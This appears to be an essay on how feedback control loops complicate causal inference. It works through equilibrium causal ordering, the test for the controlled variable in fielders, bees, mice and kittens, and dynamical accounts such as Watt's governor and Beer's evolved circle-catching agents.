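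Blom and Mooij suspect that perfect adaptation explains some puzzling results in biology. Algorithms have sometimes inferred causal arrows pointing the wrong way from data on protein signalling, the chains of reactions that carry messages within cells. Blom and Mooij modelled a chain of four proteins with negative feedback from the last to the first. After a lasting change in the stimulus, the first three proteins responded and then returned to their old levels, while the last settled at a new one. An algorithm working from the equilibrium levels could easily infer the wrong arrows for such a chain. However, they do not present the model as realistic, and they doubt that the existing data are rich enough to show how the real chain works.

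### Interventions that name an equation

Causal ordering also predicts which variables should be independent. Across many bathtubs with different taps and drains, the inflow gives no further information about the depth once the pressure is known. According to Blom and Mooij, an earlier researcher ran the PC algorithm on equilibrium data from a simulated bathtub and got the same graph as causal ordering gives. If the graph's arrows from outflow to pressure to depth were ordinary causal arrows, fixing the depth would leave the outflow and pressure unchanged, but it can change them, depending on how someone fixes the depth.

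Mooij describes three ways. With the numbers used above and a target depth of 1.6, they work out as follows.

| How the depth comes to be 1.6 | Equation replaced | Outflow through the drain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub at that height and let it overflow | outflow = inflow | 8 | 16 |
| Disable the drain and send the inflow straight to the outlet | drain equation | 12 | 16 |
| Seal the tub at that height and keep it full | pressure = gravity × depth | 12 | 36 |

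Only the sealed tub behaves as the arrows suggest. The overflowing tub reverses the order, since depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow. "Set the depth to 1.6" is therefore ambiguous, and an ordinary structural causal model cannot express the ambiguity because it assigns one equation to each variable.

Mooij solves this with a *bipartite* graph, which has one set of nodes for variables and another for equations. Each intervention is defined by both the variable it fixes and the equation it replaces. Three variables and three equations allow nine combinations, and Mooij finds that six have a unique solution. The other three correspond to experiments that cannot work. For example, nobody can hold the outflow at 8 by altering the drain while the tap delivers 12, because the bath would never stop filling.

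Kalinin reports an older objection to building new graphs for equilibrium. Judea Pearl, who did most to develop causal graphs, answered a similar problem about supply and demand by recommending a deeper level of description, at which every mechanism has a direction. For the bathtub, that means the equations for change over time. The depth rises at a rate set by inflow minus outflow, so fixing the depth would mean replacing that equation, as in the overflowing tub. The other two methods would count as changes to the drain or to the relation between depth and pressure. This removes the ambiguity only for someone who knows the dynamics, so Mooij's notation is useful to a researcher who has only the equilibrium relations.

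### A controller at equilibrium

Kennaway sets the leaky bathtub aside as a passive system, whereas a controller draws on a source of energy and leaves little or no lasting error. The difference in energy may be real, but the bathtub also leaves no lasting error, because its outflow returns to exactly the same rate as its inflow. The depth accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow just as Kennaway's controller accumulates the difference between reference and perception, so causal ordering should apply to both.

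Once settled, the controller satisfies two equations:

R − P = 0

P − O − D = 0

The reference R and the disturbance D come from outside. The upper equation has one unknown, so R determines P. That leaves O as the only unknown in the lower equation, which gives O = P − D, so P and D determine O. The graph has arrows from R to P, from P to O, and from D to O.

Physically, the output (O) and the disturbance act on the perception (P), so the ordering reverses the arrow from O to P. Perception does influence output through the controller, but with the opposite sign. The controller lowers its output when the perception rises, whereas in the equilibrium equation, O rises one for one with P.

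Kennaway designed Example 2 to show how badly correlations match causes, and it also provides a check on this graph. The controller is the same, but the reference now varies too, in the same manner as the disturbance and independently of it. Since O = R − D, the output has twice the variance of either signal, and its correlation with each should be about 0.71 (1/√2) in magnitude.

| Pair | Prediction from the equilibrium graph and equations | Kennaway's simulation |
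|---|---|---|
| Reference and perception | 1 | 0.998 |
| Perception and output | 0.71 | 0.718 |
| Reference and output | 0.71 | 0.717 |
| Disturbance and output | −0.71 | −0.718 |
| Disturbance and perception | 0 | −0.031 |
| Reference and disturbance | 0 | −0.032 |

The match is close, since the last two simulated values count as zero by Kennaway's standard. Only the error, R − P, directly drives the output, yet none of its correlations with the other four variables reaches 0.04. The error does not appear in the equilibrium graph because it is always zero at equilibrium.

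Kennaway claims that no method that depends on faithfulness can be applied to control systems, and that no extension of such methods will help. This is right if the aim is to recover the physical wiring from equilibrium data, because the disturbance acts directly on the perception but leaves no detectable correlation with it, and more data would not reveal one.

But Kennaway also concedes that the data from each example are faithful to some causal graph, though not to the real one. This description understates the value of the equilibrium graph, which correctly gives the lasting effects of outside changes. A lasting change in the reference moves both the perception and the output, while a lasting disturbance moves only the output. These are facts about what the controller does, and a doctor or engineer may care more about them than about the wiring.

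The graph misleads anyone who uses its arrow from P to O to predict the effect of jamming the output. Suppose R is 20 and D is 5, so that O settles at 15. If someone jams the output at 10, a reader following the arrow would expect the perception to stay at 20, but it falls to 15. Mooij's notation gives the right answer because jamming the output replaces R − P = 0 (the controller can no longer remove its error) and leaves P = O + D unchanged. But a researcher has to know the equations to use this notation, and the correlations do not supply them. R and P are almost identical in these data, so correlations cannot even show which of the two comes first.

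### Discovering loops from data

Some newer methods use information in the data beyond correlations and do not need to assume faithfulness. Many rely on noise that does not follow the Gaussian bell curve. If X influences Y through a linear equation, the part of Y that X does not explain is independent of X. With non-Gaussian noise, regressing X on Y instead leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, which reveals the direction of influence.

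Oh, Han and Park (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, apply this idea to linear systems with cycles. They prove that observational data can identify which variables belong to the same feedback group and all the links between groups. Within a feedback group, each variable can reach every other along the arrows. The method does not recover the arrows inside a group, so for a loop between O and P it would show only that the two belong to the same group.

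Even this takes a certain amount of data. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to

s log(ep/s) + d log(ep/d)

where p is the number of variables, s the size of the largest group, d the largest number of outside variables feeding directly into one group, and e about 2.718. With 100 variables, enlarging the biggest group from 10 to 20 raises the first term from about 33 to 52. That cost remains even if no arrows connect the groups.

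This result does not cover Kennaway's controllers. Their signals are Gaussian, and Oh and colleagues allow at most one Gaussian source of noise. The proof also requires every part of the system to have a unique solution when the rest is held fixed. The accumulating controller does not meet that condition, as we saw with the thermostat that had ice on its sensor. The result would cover a proportional controller with non-Gaussian noise.

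Finding the direction of the arrows inside a loop is harder. With R = 0, a proportional loop has the equations O = −GP + noise and P = fO + D. Solving each equation for the other variable gives P = (noise − O)/G and O = (P − D)/f, which describe a different loop but produce identical data. Ni explains that when cycles do not overlap, researchers can choose between such versions by keeping the stable one. In a two-variable loop, the coefficients multiply to −fG in one version and −1/(fG) in the other, so only one version can converge when the two variables are updated in turn.

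This rule gives the wrong version when control is strong. With f = 2 and G = 50, the product is −100 for the true loop and −0.01 for the false one, so the rule selects the loop in which the output follows the inverse of the environment. This is the behavioural illusion again. A result for nonlinear pairs that Ni also reviews has a similar limit, because it assumes that the product of the two slopes is below 1 in absolute value everywhere. Both approaches suit loops that settle when each variable is calculated in turn, but most useful control loops are too strong to settle this way.

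Hidden common causes add to the difficulty. Ni reports that Dai and colleagues (2026) worked out which linear non-Gaussian graphs with cycles and hidden variables produce the same data. Their procedure returns a class of candidate graphs.

Measured influences from outside the system can narrow the choice. Statisticians call such an influence an *instrument* if it acts directly on only one variable in the system. Ni describes two results from 2025. Jin and colleagues can identify overlapping cycles if the noise is non-Gaussian and every cycle contains a variable with its own instrument. Sarkar and colleagues allow Gaussian noise and hidden common causes, but in their basic result every variable needs an instrument.

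In the proportional loop, the reference R is an instrument for the output O, and the disturbance D is an instrument for the perception P. Dividing the effect of R on P by its effect on O gives f, even when control is strong. Dividing the effect of D on O by its effect on P gives −G, but when control is strong, the effect on P is small and easily lost in noise. In the accumulating controller at equilibrium, D has no effect on P, so the ratio that should give the gain has a denominator of zero.

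## Experiments that find what an animal or person is controlling

Because of the behavioural illusion, a control system's responses are a poor guide to what goes on inside it. But good control also leaves a clue, because a variable that should have changed hardly moves. Powers built a procedure on this, the test for the controlled variable:

1. Propose a variable that the person or animal might be controlling.
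2. Apply a disturbance that would change the variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Calculate how far the variable would move without control.
4. Compare this with how far it actually moves. If the two match, reject the variable and propose another.
5. Check that the person or animal senses the variable, and that its own actions hold the variable steady.

The last step guards against mistaking something that is just hard to move for something that is being controlled. A heavy table barely shifts when someone leans on it, but it isn't controlling its position. If a cursor stays on target after the experimenter unplugs the person's mouse, something other than the person is keeping it there.

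Suppose a person has agreed to keep a rectangle on a screen "the same size", which could mean the same area or the same perimeter. A computer changes the rectangle's width, and the person can change only its height. The rectangle starts at 10 by 10 centimetres, the computer widens it to 16, and the person reduces the height to 6.3.

| Candidate variable | At the start | Predicted without control | Observed | Share of the predicted change |
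|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (cm²) | 100 | 160 | 100.8 | 1% |
| Perimeter (cm) | 40 | 52 | 44.6 | 38% |

The person seems to be controlling area, or something very close to it. But the perimeter also moved much less than it would have without control, so an experimenter who tested only the perimeter might have concluded that the person was controlling that. Holding one variable steady tends to steady anything related to it, so the experimenter has to compare several candidates, using disturbances that affect them differently. If the computer had widened the rectangle only to 10.5, perfect control of area would have put the height at 9.52 and perfect control of perimeter at 9.50, and normal hand tremor would have hidden the difference.

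When the disturbance varies continuously, experimenters can divide the variable's observed variance by the variance it would have had if the person had done nothing. They then take the negative logarithm of this ratio, so that better control gets a higher score. If the variance would have been 400, an observed variance of 40 gives a score of 1 in base 10, and an observed variance of 4 gives a score of 2.

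### Distance or angle in pursuit tracking

Marken used this score in a task where people move a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moves up and down beside it. Most researchers assume that people control the vertical distance between the two, but Marken also considered the angle of the line joining them. A vertical miss of 10 pixels makes an angle of 5.7° when target and cursor are 100 pixels apart horizontally, but only 0.6° when they are 980 pixels apart. Someone controlling the angle should therefore track less accurately at wide separations, because the same miss produces a smaller perceived error, which lowers the loop gain.

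People could not change the horizontal separation with the mouse, so Marken could not test whether they resisted changes in it. Instead, he simulated one controller of the angle and another of the distance, and compared both with two people, one of them apparently Marken, who each did ten one-minute trials. Both people tracked worse as the separation grew. The angle model accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in their scores across separations, and the distance model for 51 per cent.

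Marken then modified the distance model by assuming that people cannot see small misses, and that the range of misses they cannot see widens with separation. With four fitted widths for this range, the distance model matched the scores. The angle model needed only one extra number, for a small amount of random noise in the output. The moment-by-moment cursor movements fitted the angle model better for both people. Their cursors wandered around the target more at wide separations, as in the angle model, while the distance model's cursor stayed a fixed distance away from it.

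This is a good demonstration of how to separate candidates that give the same overall score, but the evidence for angle is modest. The sample was only two people. The formula also fails at zero separation, which Marken included, because any miss then makes an angle of 90°. A distance model might also have wandered around the target if its perception had become noisier with separation instead of having a blind zone.

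### Running to catch a fly ball

Researchers have tested rival candidates more thoroughly for catching a high ball in baseball. McLeod and Dienes explain the geometry, which Seville Chapman published in 1968. Let α be the angle at which a fielder looks up at a ball on a parabolic path. The tangent of α rises at a constant rate only if the fielder is standing where the ball will land. The reason is that the ball's height at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is gravity and T is the total flight time, while its horizontal distance from the landing place is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. Dividing one by the other gives

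tan α = gt/(2v)

The table shows this for a ball that stays in the air for 4 seconds and lands 40 metres from the bat.

| Fielder's distance from the bat | tan α after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m (ball lands here) | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 | Steady |
| 50 m (ball lands in front) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.74 | Slows down |
| 35 m (ball lands behind) | 0.59 | 1.31 | 2.94 | Speeds up |

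A fielder can therefore reach the ball without knowing its speed, its distance or where it will land, by running back when tan α accelerates and forward when it decelerates. This strategy is called optical acceleration cancellation. In the terms of the test, the controlled variable is the acceleration of tan α, and its reference value is zero.

There are two main rivals. In the linear optical trajectory strategy, fielders run so that the ball's image appears to follow a straight line. In the other, they use a mental model of ball flight to predict the landing point and then run there. All of these strategies lead to similar paths and successful catches on ordinary fly balls, so watching such catches cannot show which one fielders use.

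Brown University (2010) describes how Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren distinguished between these explanations using virtual balls that moved in physically impossible ways. Eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran after the balls in a 40-by-40-foot space. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010), the researchers made the ball come down along a straight line instead of a parabola. For a fielder already standing at the end of that line, the ball stays at a fixed angle, so tan α abruptly stops rising. In ordinary flight, a slowdown like this would mean the ball was going to land in front of the fielder. The players' movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation better than either rival explanation.

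Some real balls also follow unusual paths. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes towering pop-ups whose spin makes them speed up horizontally after the highest point, sometimes in loops. Infielders often waver back and forth beneath them. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite this work as confirmation that fielders keep cancelling optical acceleration even in extreme cases. Relying on optical acceleration would be expected to make fielders waver under these balls, but a fielder who predicted the landing point without allowing for spin would also go wrong.

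The predictive account has since returned in a more flexible form. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, analysed how 11 people chased virtual footballs under gravity that was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. In their model, the runner combines visual information with assumed values for gravity and the ball's size to estimate where the ball will land and how soon, and updates both estimates while running. This model reproduced the way gravity changed people's paths. A version of optical acceleration cancellation that also handles sideways movement did not, even with extra adjustable settings. The best-fitting model gave Earth's gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity 0.81, as if people were partly relying on the gravity they were used to.

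Aguado and López-Moliner point out that the two models predict almost the same paths at normal gravity, and they think this is why Fink and colleagues' results favoured the optical strategy. This explanation is incomplete because Fink and colleagues also used impossible trajectories, while Aguado and López-Moliner tested only parabolas. A fair comparison would test both models on both kinds of trajectory.

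The predictive model still has a closed loop, because running changes what the person sees, which changes the next estimate. The estimated gap between the runner and the landing place could be a third candidate for the controlled variable. The experiments give good evidence that people steer continuously by sight, but they do not establish which perception people control.

How much fielders need to see is also uncertain. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports the view of Chodosh and colleagues that real fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. Their example was Willie Mays, who turned his back on the ball before a famous catch in the 1954 World Series. According to Brown University's account, however, the catch is famous because fielders rarely do this. Participants in Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment looked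 at the ball more than 90 per cent of the time it was visible, but this doesn't prove that they were using what they saw.

*Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* describes a better check, in which Bosco and colleagues hid the ball for part of its descent in a simulated baseball game. People who could see the whole flight seemed to combine feedback with prediction, while people who lost sight of the ball relied mostly on prediction. If they had not seen the altered flights before, their errors were consistent with assuming normal gravity. Seeing the ball improved control in this task, but people still moved purposefully when it was hidden.

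*Computational elements of natural vision* raises another problem for the rival strategies, which is how people would choose between rules for catching if they have several. The review describes a model that instead treats catching as stochastic optimal feedback control, in which a person chooses the movements that work best given uncertain sensing and action. The rules that researchers have observed could then be by-products of a single, more general method.

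### Honeybees in the wind

In an outdoor experiment reported in *Living Control Systems*, Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025) trained 14 honeybees to land on an orange dot with a drop of sugar solution. As a disturbance, they placed a small fan 20 centimetres away, blowing at about 3.6 metres per second. After three trials with the fan off, each bee was due to make nine landings with it on, three for each of three fan positions.

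Thirteen of the 14 bees landed on every windy trial, and the other never landed while the fan was on. The bees often made several approaches, and one made 16 on its first windy trial. On 111 of the 114 landings the researchers could score, the final approach was into the wind. The researchers kept moving the fan, so the bees were following the wind direction rather than a fixed route.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the bees were controlling their distance from the food, with a reference value of zero. The experiment shows that bees can reach the same goal by different routes despite a disturbance. It doesn't establish that distance is the controlled variable, because a bee that reaches the food has reduced its distance to zero whatever it was controlling on the way. The researchers did not calculate where the wind would have carried a bee that made no correction, test another candidate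 variable or block any of the bees' senses.

The researchers mention a more specific candidate for what the bee controls, the rate at which the image of the surface expands. Earlier work found that landing bees hold this rate roughly constant, which slows them almost to a stop at touchdown. An experimenter could test this by making a patterned surface expand or shrink as the bee approaches. The preference for flying into the wind may come from the bee controlling its stability or airspeed, alongside whatever brings it to the food.

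### Yin's case against linear neuroscience

Henry Yin, a neuroscientist at Duke University, believes his field has made the mistake this test is meant to correct. Yin (2020) argues in *The crisis in neuroscience* that organisms are collections of closed-loop control systems, so methods for analysing one-way systems can give misleading results. Yin (2025) adds in *Aligning brain and behavior* that neuroscientists measure brains far better than behaviour. They often sort behaviour into categories, such as a correct or incorrect choice, and look for neurons that respond to each. Yin instead proposes a hierarchy of feedback controllers with reference values inside the organism.

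Yin's laboratory looked for the signals of such a controller in mice. In *A striatal interneuron circuit for continuous target pursuit*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2019) trained mice to follow a sugar spout that moved from side to side, and used motion capture to measure the positions of the mice and the spout 100 times a second. They recorded 453 neurons from 24 mice in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to control movement. Among the interneurons, which inhibit nearby neurons, 56 per cent tracked the distance to the spout. Among the projection neurons, which carry the striatum's output, 32 per cent tracked the mouse's velocity. A neuron was counted as tracking a variable only if its correlation with that variable exceeded 0.75 and was higher than its correlation with the alternatives.

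Kim and colleagues propose that each projection neuron receives a distance signal from the cortex, minus a slightly delayed copy of it from the interneurons. The difference shows how the distance is changing and becomes a command to speed up or slow down. This circuit can only be part of a controller. It would never bring a mouse to a stationary spout 10 millimetres away, because an unchanging distance produces no command.

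The researchers also used light to alter the interneurons' activity. Exciting the interneurons made the mice slow down and fall further behind the spout, while inhibiting them made the mice speed up and stay closer. But longer-lasting suppression with a toxin or a drug made the mice follow the spout for less of the time. The interneurons therefore affect pursuit, although Kim and colleagues concede that the cells might also be needed for perceiving distance.

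The study is incomplete as a test for the controlled variable. Kim and colleagues counted a mouse as following only if it stayed within a small zone around the spout for at least 0.8 seconds, so the distance during following was small by definition. They compared distance with velocity, acceleration and reward, but not with the angle between the head and the spout. Many of the "distance" neurons fired most when the spout was far to one side and least when it was far to the other, so an angle might fit them as well, as it fitted Marken's trackers.

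In more recent work from the laboratory, *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) recorded from the substantia nigra pars reticulata while mice reached for water. This region is a main output of the basal ganglia, the group of brain regions that includes the striatum. Its overall activity rose during reaching, whereas in the standard account its activity normally suppresses movement and a pause allows it. Suppressing the region with light for only 12.5 milliseconds could abort a reach, and exciting it for the same time made the paw move faster. When a pause in activity interrupted the outward part of a reach, the mice started again once activity recovered. This suggests that the goal outlasted the interrupted movement, although Ruan and Yin did not test which perception the mice were controlling.

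Other laboratories have reached partly similar conclusions. Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, found that activity in the same region in rats mainly tracked position and velocity, and that neurons rescaled their firing depending on whether the rats ran several metres or moved a paw a few centimetres. Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, also found detailed, changing activity in mice, but interpret it as permitting some movements and suppressing others. The evidence therefore counts against a simple on–off gate, but more detailed gating remains possible.

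Yin is right that a correlation between stimulus and response can mislead researchers when the loop is closed. The broader criticism of neuroscience is harder to accept, because Yin's own strongest evidence comes from input–output experiments, in which researchers use light pulses to change the activity of neurons and measure the effect on behaviour. These experiments are informative because the pulses briefly override part of the loop.

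Many neuroscientists already model feedback. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, want models of the brain that can produce behaviour when connected to a body and an environment, and they credit the cyberneticians Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby, as well as Powers. They treat the brain as a controller whose objectives researchers must infer from data, a problem close to the one Powers's test addresses. Unlike Yin, they find recordings from isolated parts of the system useful, because these recordings narrow down the possible complete models. They also propose training models on both open- and closed-loop data. Their paper is a research plan, so it doesn't yet show that this approach will recover the right objectives.

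### Kittens on a carousel

All these experiments used animals or people that could already control their movements by sight. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein asked whether kittens need a closed loop to develop this ability. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from daily sessions in a carousel with striped walls. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness, while the other rode in a small gondola that copied the first kitten's movements. Both saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten's steps changed the view.

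The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as a surface approached, and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff (a glass-covered drop). The riding kittens did not reliably stretch out their paws and stepped onto the two sides about equally often. They recovered after a couple of days of moving freely in the light.

The experiment is good evidence that visual experience alone was not enough for kittens to develop normal visually guided movement. The riding kittens may still have been able to see depth, because the tests required them to act on what they saw. They could also move their legs in the gondola without any matching change in the view, so they may have learned to ignore sight when moving their legs. They may have paid less attention, too, because they did not choose where to look or go. Hurley's claim that perception is impossible without agency would need much stronger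 evidence than this.

### Limits of the test

A person can change a reference value during an experiment. Someone keeping a rectangle's area at 100 might decide that 150 looks better, and this deliberate change would look like poor control in the variance score. The experimenter can also check whether the variable moves with the disturbance. If the area drifts in a way unrelated to the computer's changes in width, the person may still be controlling the area around a moving reference. This check works only if the reference changes independently of the disturbance. A person who decides to enlarge the rectangle whenever it gets wider would look like someone who wasn't controlling area at all.

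The test can also miss control in fast actions. A rapid eye movement is over before the person can use what they see to correct it, so they won't oppose a disturbance during the movement, even if the movement has a goal. The experimenter can sometimes apply the test over a series of attempts instead. Someone given heavier darts will miss at first and then adjust, which suggests they are controlling where the darts land.

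A controlled variable may also explain only part of a task. Fielders can get to a ball within reach by running so as to cancel its optical acceleration, but they also have to judge whether they can reach it. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not base this judgement on optical acceleration cancellation.

Planning and language are harder still to test. A chess move might threaten a piece, strengthen the centre or set a trap, and an opponent's reply could disturb all of these at once. To apply the test, an experimenter would need a way to measure each of these and a prediction of how it would change if the player did nothing to defend it. A speaker who rephrases a sentence when the listener frowns may be controlling how well the listener seems to understand, or how friendly the listener seems. Supporters of perceptual control theory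 have applied the test beyond movement, including to how college freshmen maintain their self-image. But a model's close fit to the movements of a cursor gives little reason to expect an equally close fit to an argument or a plan.

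## Brain, body and world as one coupled dynamical system

The test for the controlled variable is used to find a quantity that a person or animal holds steady. Dynamical cognitive science aims more broadly to describe how the whole state of an agent and its surroundings changes from moment to moment. Two systems are *coupled* when the state of each affects how the other changes. Dynamicists treat brain, body and environment as coupled systems, and can also describe them together as one larger system. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the best-known case for this approach in 1995, using the steam engine's centrifugal governor as his main example.

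### The Watt governor

In the late eighteenth century, James Watt needed to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the fire's heat and the engine's load varied. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, describes how Watt adapted a mechanism already used in windmills. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a metal ball on the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. The mechanism therefore controls the engine's speed by negative feedback.

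The equation for the arms is

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the arm angle, and each term on the right contributes to it.

The first term is the outward effect of spinning, which grows with the square of the spindle's speed, nω. It also depends on sin θ, because balls further from the spindle travel in a wider circle, and on cos θ, because an outward push has less leverage on arms already close to horizontal. The second term is gravity, which pulls the balls back down as it would a pendulum. The third is friction, which opposes any movement of the arms. Without friction, the arms would overshoot and keep swinging.

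At a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms cancel, so cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms half a metre long, this gives the following angles.

| Spindle speed (turns per minute) | Resting angle of the arms |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0° (hanging straight down) |
| 50 | 44° |
| 60 | 60° |
| 70 | 69° |

A second equation, which van Gelder gave only in outline, describes how the engine's speed changes with the valve setting, the load and the fire. Speed affects the arm angle through the first equation, and the arm angle affects speed through the second because it sets the valve. Like the proportional thermostat, the governor leaves a small lasting error. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, which needs lower arms, so the engine runs a little slower than before.

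### A governor that calculates

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor, which would repeat these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, then calculate the change in pressure needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it.
4. Adjust the valve and return to step 1.

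The computational governor uses representations, such as a number that stands for the speed, and computes with them. It works in a repeating sequence and consists of modules with separate jobs. Van Gelder thought that a device with any one of these features would normally have the others, and that Watt's governor has none. Its arms, valve and flywheel all move at once, each continuously affecting the others.

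Both governors are closed loops, so feedback does not distinguish them. A computational governor could also hold the speed well if it ran through its steps quickly and moved the valve by a suitable fraction each time, which was Powers's remedy for loops calculated one step at a time. The example shows that a task that seems to require calculation can be done without it. It does not establish that brains work this way, and van Gelder presented that idea only as a viable alternative to computation.

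### The dynamical hypothesis

In 1995 van Gelder proposed that cognitive systems are dynamical systems, and that cognition is their movement through their possible states. However, a digital computer is also a dynamical system on the broad definition, since its variables change by a rule that depends on their current values. In 1998 van Gelder therefore gave a narrower definition that requires a system to be *quantitative*, meaning that its behaviour must depend on the distances between its states and, usually, on how much time passes. A computer running at half speed still gets the same answer, but a governor whose arms responded half as fast would control the engine differently.

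The 1998 version also separates the *nature hypothesis*, that cognitive agents are dynamical systems in this sense, from the *knowledge hypothesis*, that people can and should understand them with the methods of dynamics. Either could be true without the other. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but an engineer usually does better to treat them as ones and zeros. Conversely, cars on a motorway are separate objects whose drivers make separate decisions, yet equations for fluid flow can describe the traffic well.

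One of van Gelder's examples of dynamical understanding was the work of Scott Kelso, who studied people wagging both index fingers in time. At low speeds they can keep up two patterns. In one, the fingers point inwards together and then outwards together. In the other, they move in parallel like windscreen wipers. As people speed up, the wiper pattern breaks down and the fingers switch to the first pattern. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, gives the equation that Kelso and two colleagues used:

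dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is how far out of step the fingers are, from 0° for the first pattern to 180° for the wipers, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Suppose φ is 170° and a is 1. If b is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.17, so φ rises to 180° and the wiper pattern recovers. If b is 0.1, it is about −0.11, and φ falls to 0°. The wiper pattern is an attractor only when b/a is above 0.25. The equation also predicts that someone who has switched will not switch back just by slowing down.

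This supports the knowledge hypothesis for one kind of movement. It has less bearing on the nature hypothesis, because the equation describes the fingers but not the nerves and muscles that move them. Even Beer, a leading dynamicist, argues in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that dynamical approaches are too varied to fit under a single "dynamical hypothesis", and that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything by itself.

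### An agent that catches circles

Randall Beer's own work provides more detailed cases. Beer uses artificial evolution to produce simulated agents that are "minimally cognitive", which means they do the simplest things that raise interesting questions about cognition. In the version Zednik describes, an agent moves left and right along the bottom of a two-dimensional world while a circle or a diamond falls towards it. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

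The agent has seven sensors that look upwards along a fan of rays, and each gives a signal that depends on the distance to the object along its ray. Seven sensory neurons pass these signals to five interneurons, which also affect one another and drive two motor neurons. Each neuron follows a version of this equation:

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + bⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The neuron's activity is sᵢ. The term −sᵢ makes the activity fade, and the time constant τᵢ determines how slowly it changes. The sum combines the outputs of other neurons, each multiplied by a connection weight w. The function σ keeps a neuron's output between 0 and 1, while the gain g and the bias b determine how sharply and at what level the neuron becomes active. Only sensory neurons receive the external input Iᵢ.

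Two more equations describe movement. The agent's sideways velocity is five times the difference between the outputs of the motor neurons, and the object falls at a constant speed of 3. With one equation for each of the 14 neurons, this makes 16 equations for the whole simulation.

Even one neuron of this kind can hold a trace of the past. Suppose it excites itself with a weight of 10, has a gain of 1 and a bias of −5, and receives no other input. Its activity settles at about 0.07 if it starts below 5 and at about 9.93 if it starts above 5. A brief input that raises its activity above 5 therefore leaves the neuron active after the input ends. With this kind of memory, a network's behaviour can depend on its history as well as its present input.

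Beer set the weights, biases and time constants with an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many candidate networks on the task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, evolved new agents with the same neural architecture, body and environment. From a starting population of 100, a fully competent agent emerged after several thousand generations. It performed well when objects started at different distances to its left or right. Agents with this architecture cannot deal with an object that falls from directly overhead or outside the range of their sensors. The two halves of the network mirror each other, so in these cases nothing would make the agent move one way rather than the other.

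Beer's agent evolved an unexpected strategy of moving repeatedly from side to side under the falling object before settling beneath a circle or moving off to one side of a diamond. To explain this scanning, Beer divided the 16 equations into an embodied brain (the 14 neurons) and an environment (the two positions). He then imagined freezing the object at one place relative to the agent, so that the sensory input stayed fixed, and worked out the velocity at which the network would eventually settle. Repeating this for every place gives a map of where the network would drive the agent towards the object, where it would drive the agent away, and where it could do either.

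In an actual trial the agent keeps moving, so its input changes before the network has settled. The agent reverses if it stays long enough in a region where the map points the other way, and overshoots if it crosses the region quickly. The maps for circles and diamonds differ, so the sequences of overshoots and reversals differ too. The final choice therefore depends on how long the agent spends in each region, which depends on its own earlier movements.

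Beer concluded that the network alone does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, and that the distinction arises only as network, body and environment interact. This is true in the sense that the movements produce the sensory inputs, and the network evolved to work with inputs produced in that way. But the equations contain no randomness, so a network started in the same state and given a recording of its inputs from a circle trial would produce the same motor signals as before. It would respond differently to a recording from a diamond trial. The network can therefore distinguish the two input streams without a closed loop, although it needs the loop to generate them.

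### When and how the agent decides

Fitzpatrick looked for the moment of decision by swapping one shape for the other in mid-fall. The agent responded to the new shape only if the swap came early enough, even when it had the object in full view. Fitzpatrick then suddenly perturbed each interneuron at different times. Perturbing three of the five had little effect on the outcome at any time. Perturbing either of the other two could turn avoidance into capture, but only during a period that roughly matched the one in the swapping experiment.

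These results also show why recordings of neurons can mislead. Every interneuron's activity correlated with the object's width, because all the sensory neurons feed into all the interneurons and the interneurons feed into each other. Only the kicks, which briefly disturbed the loop from outside, showed which neurons mattered and when. The light pulses in the mouse experiments likewise revealed what correlations within the loop had hidden.

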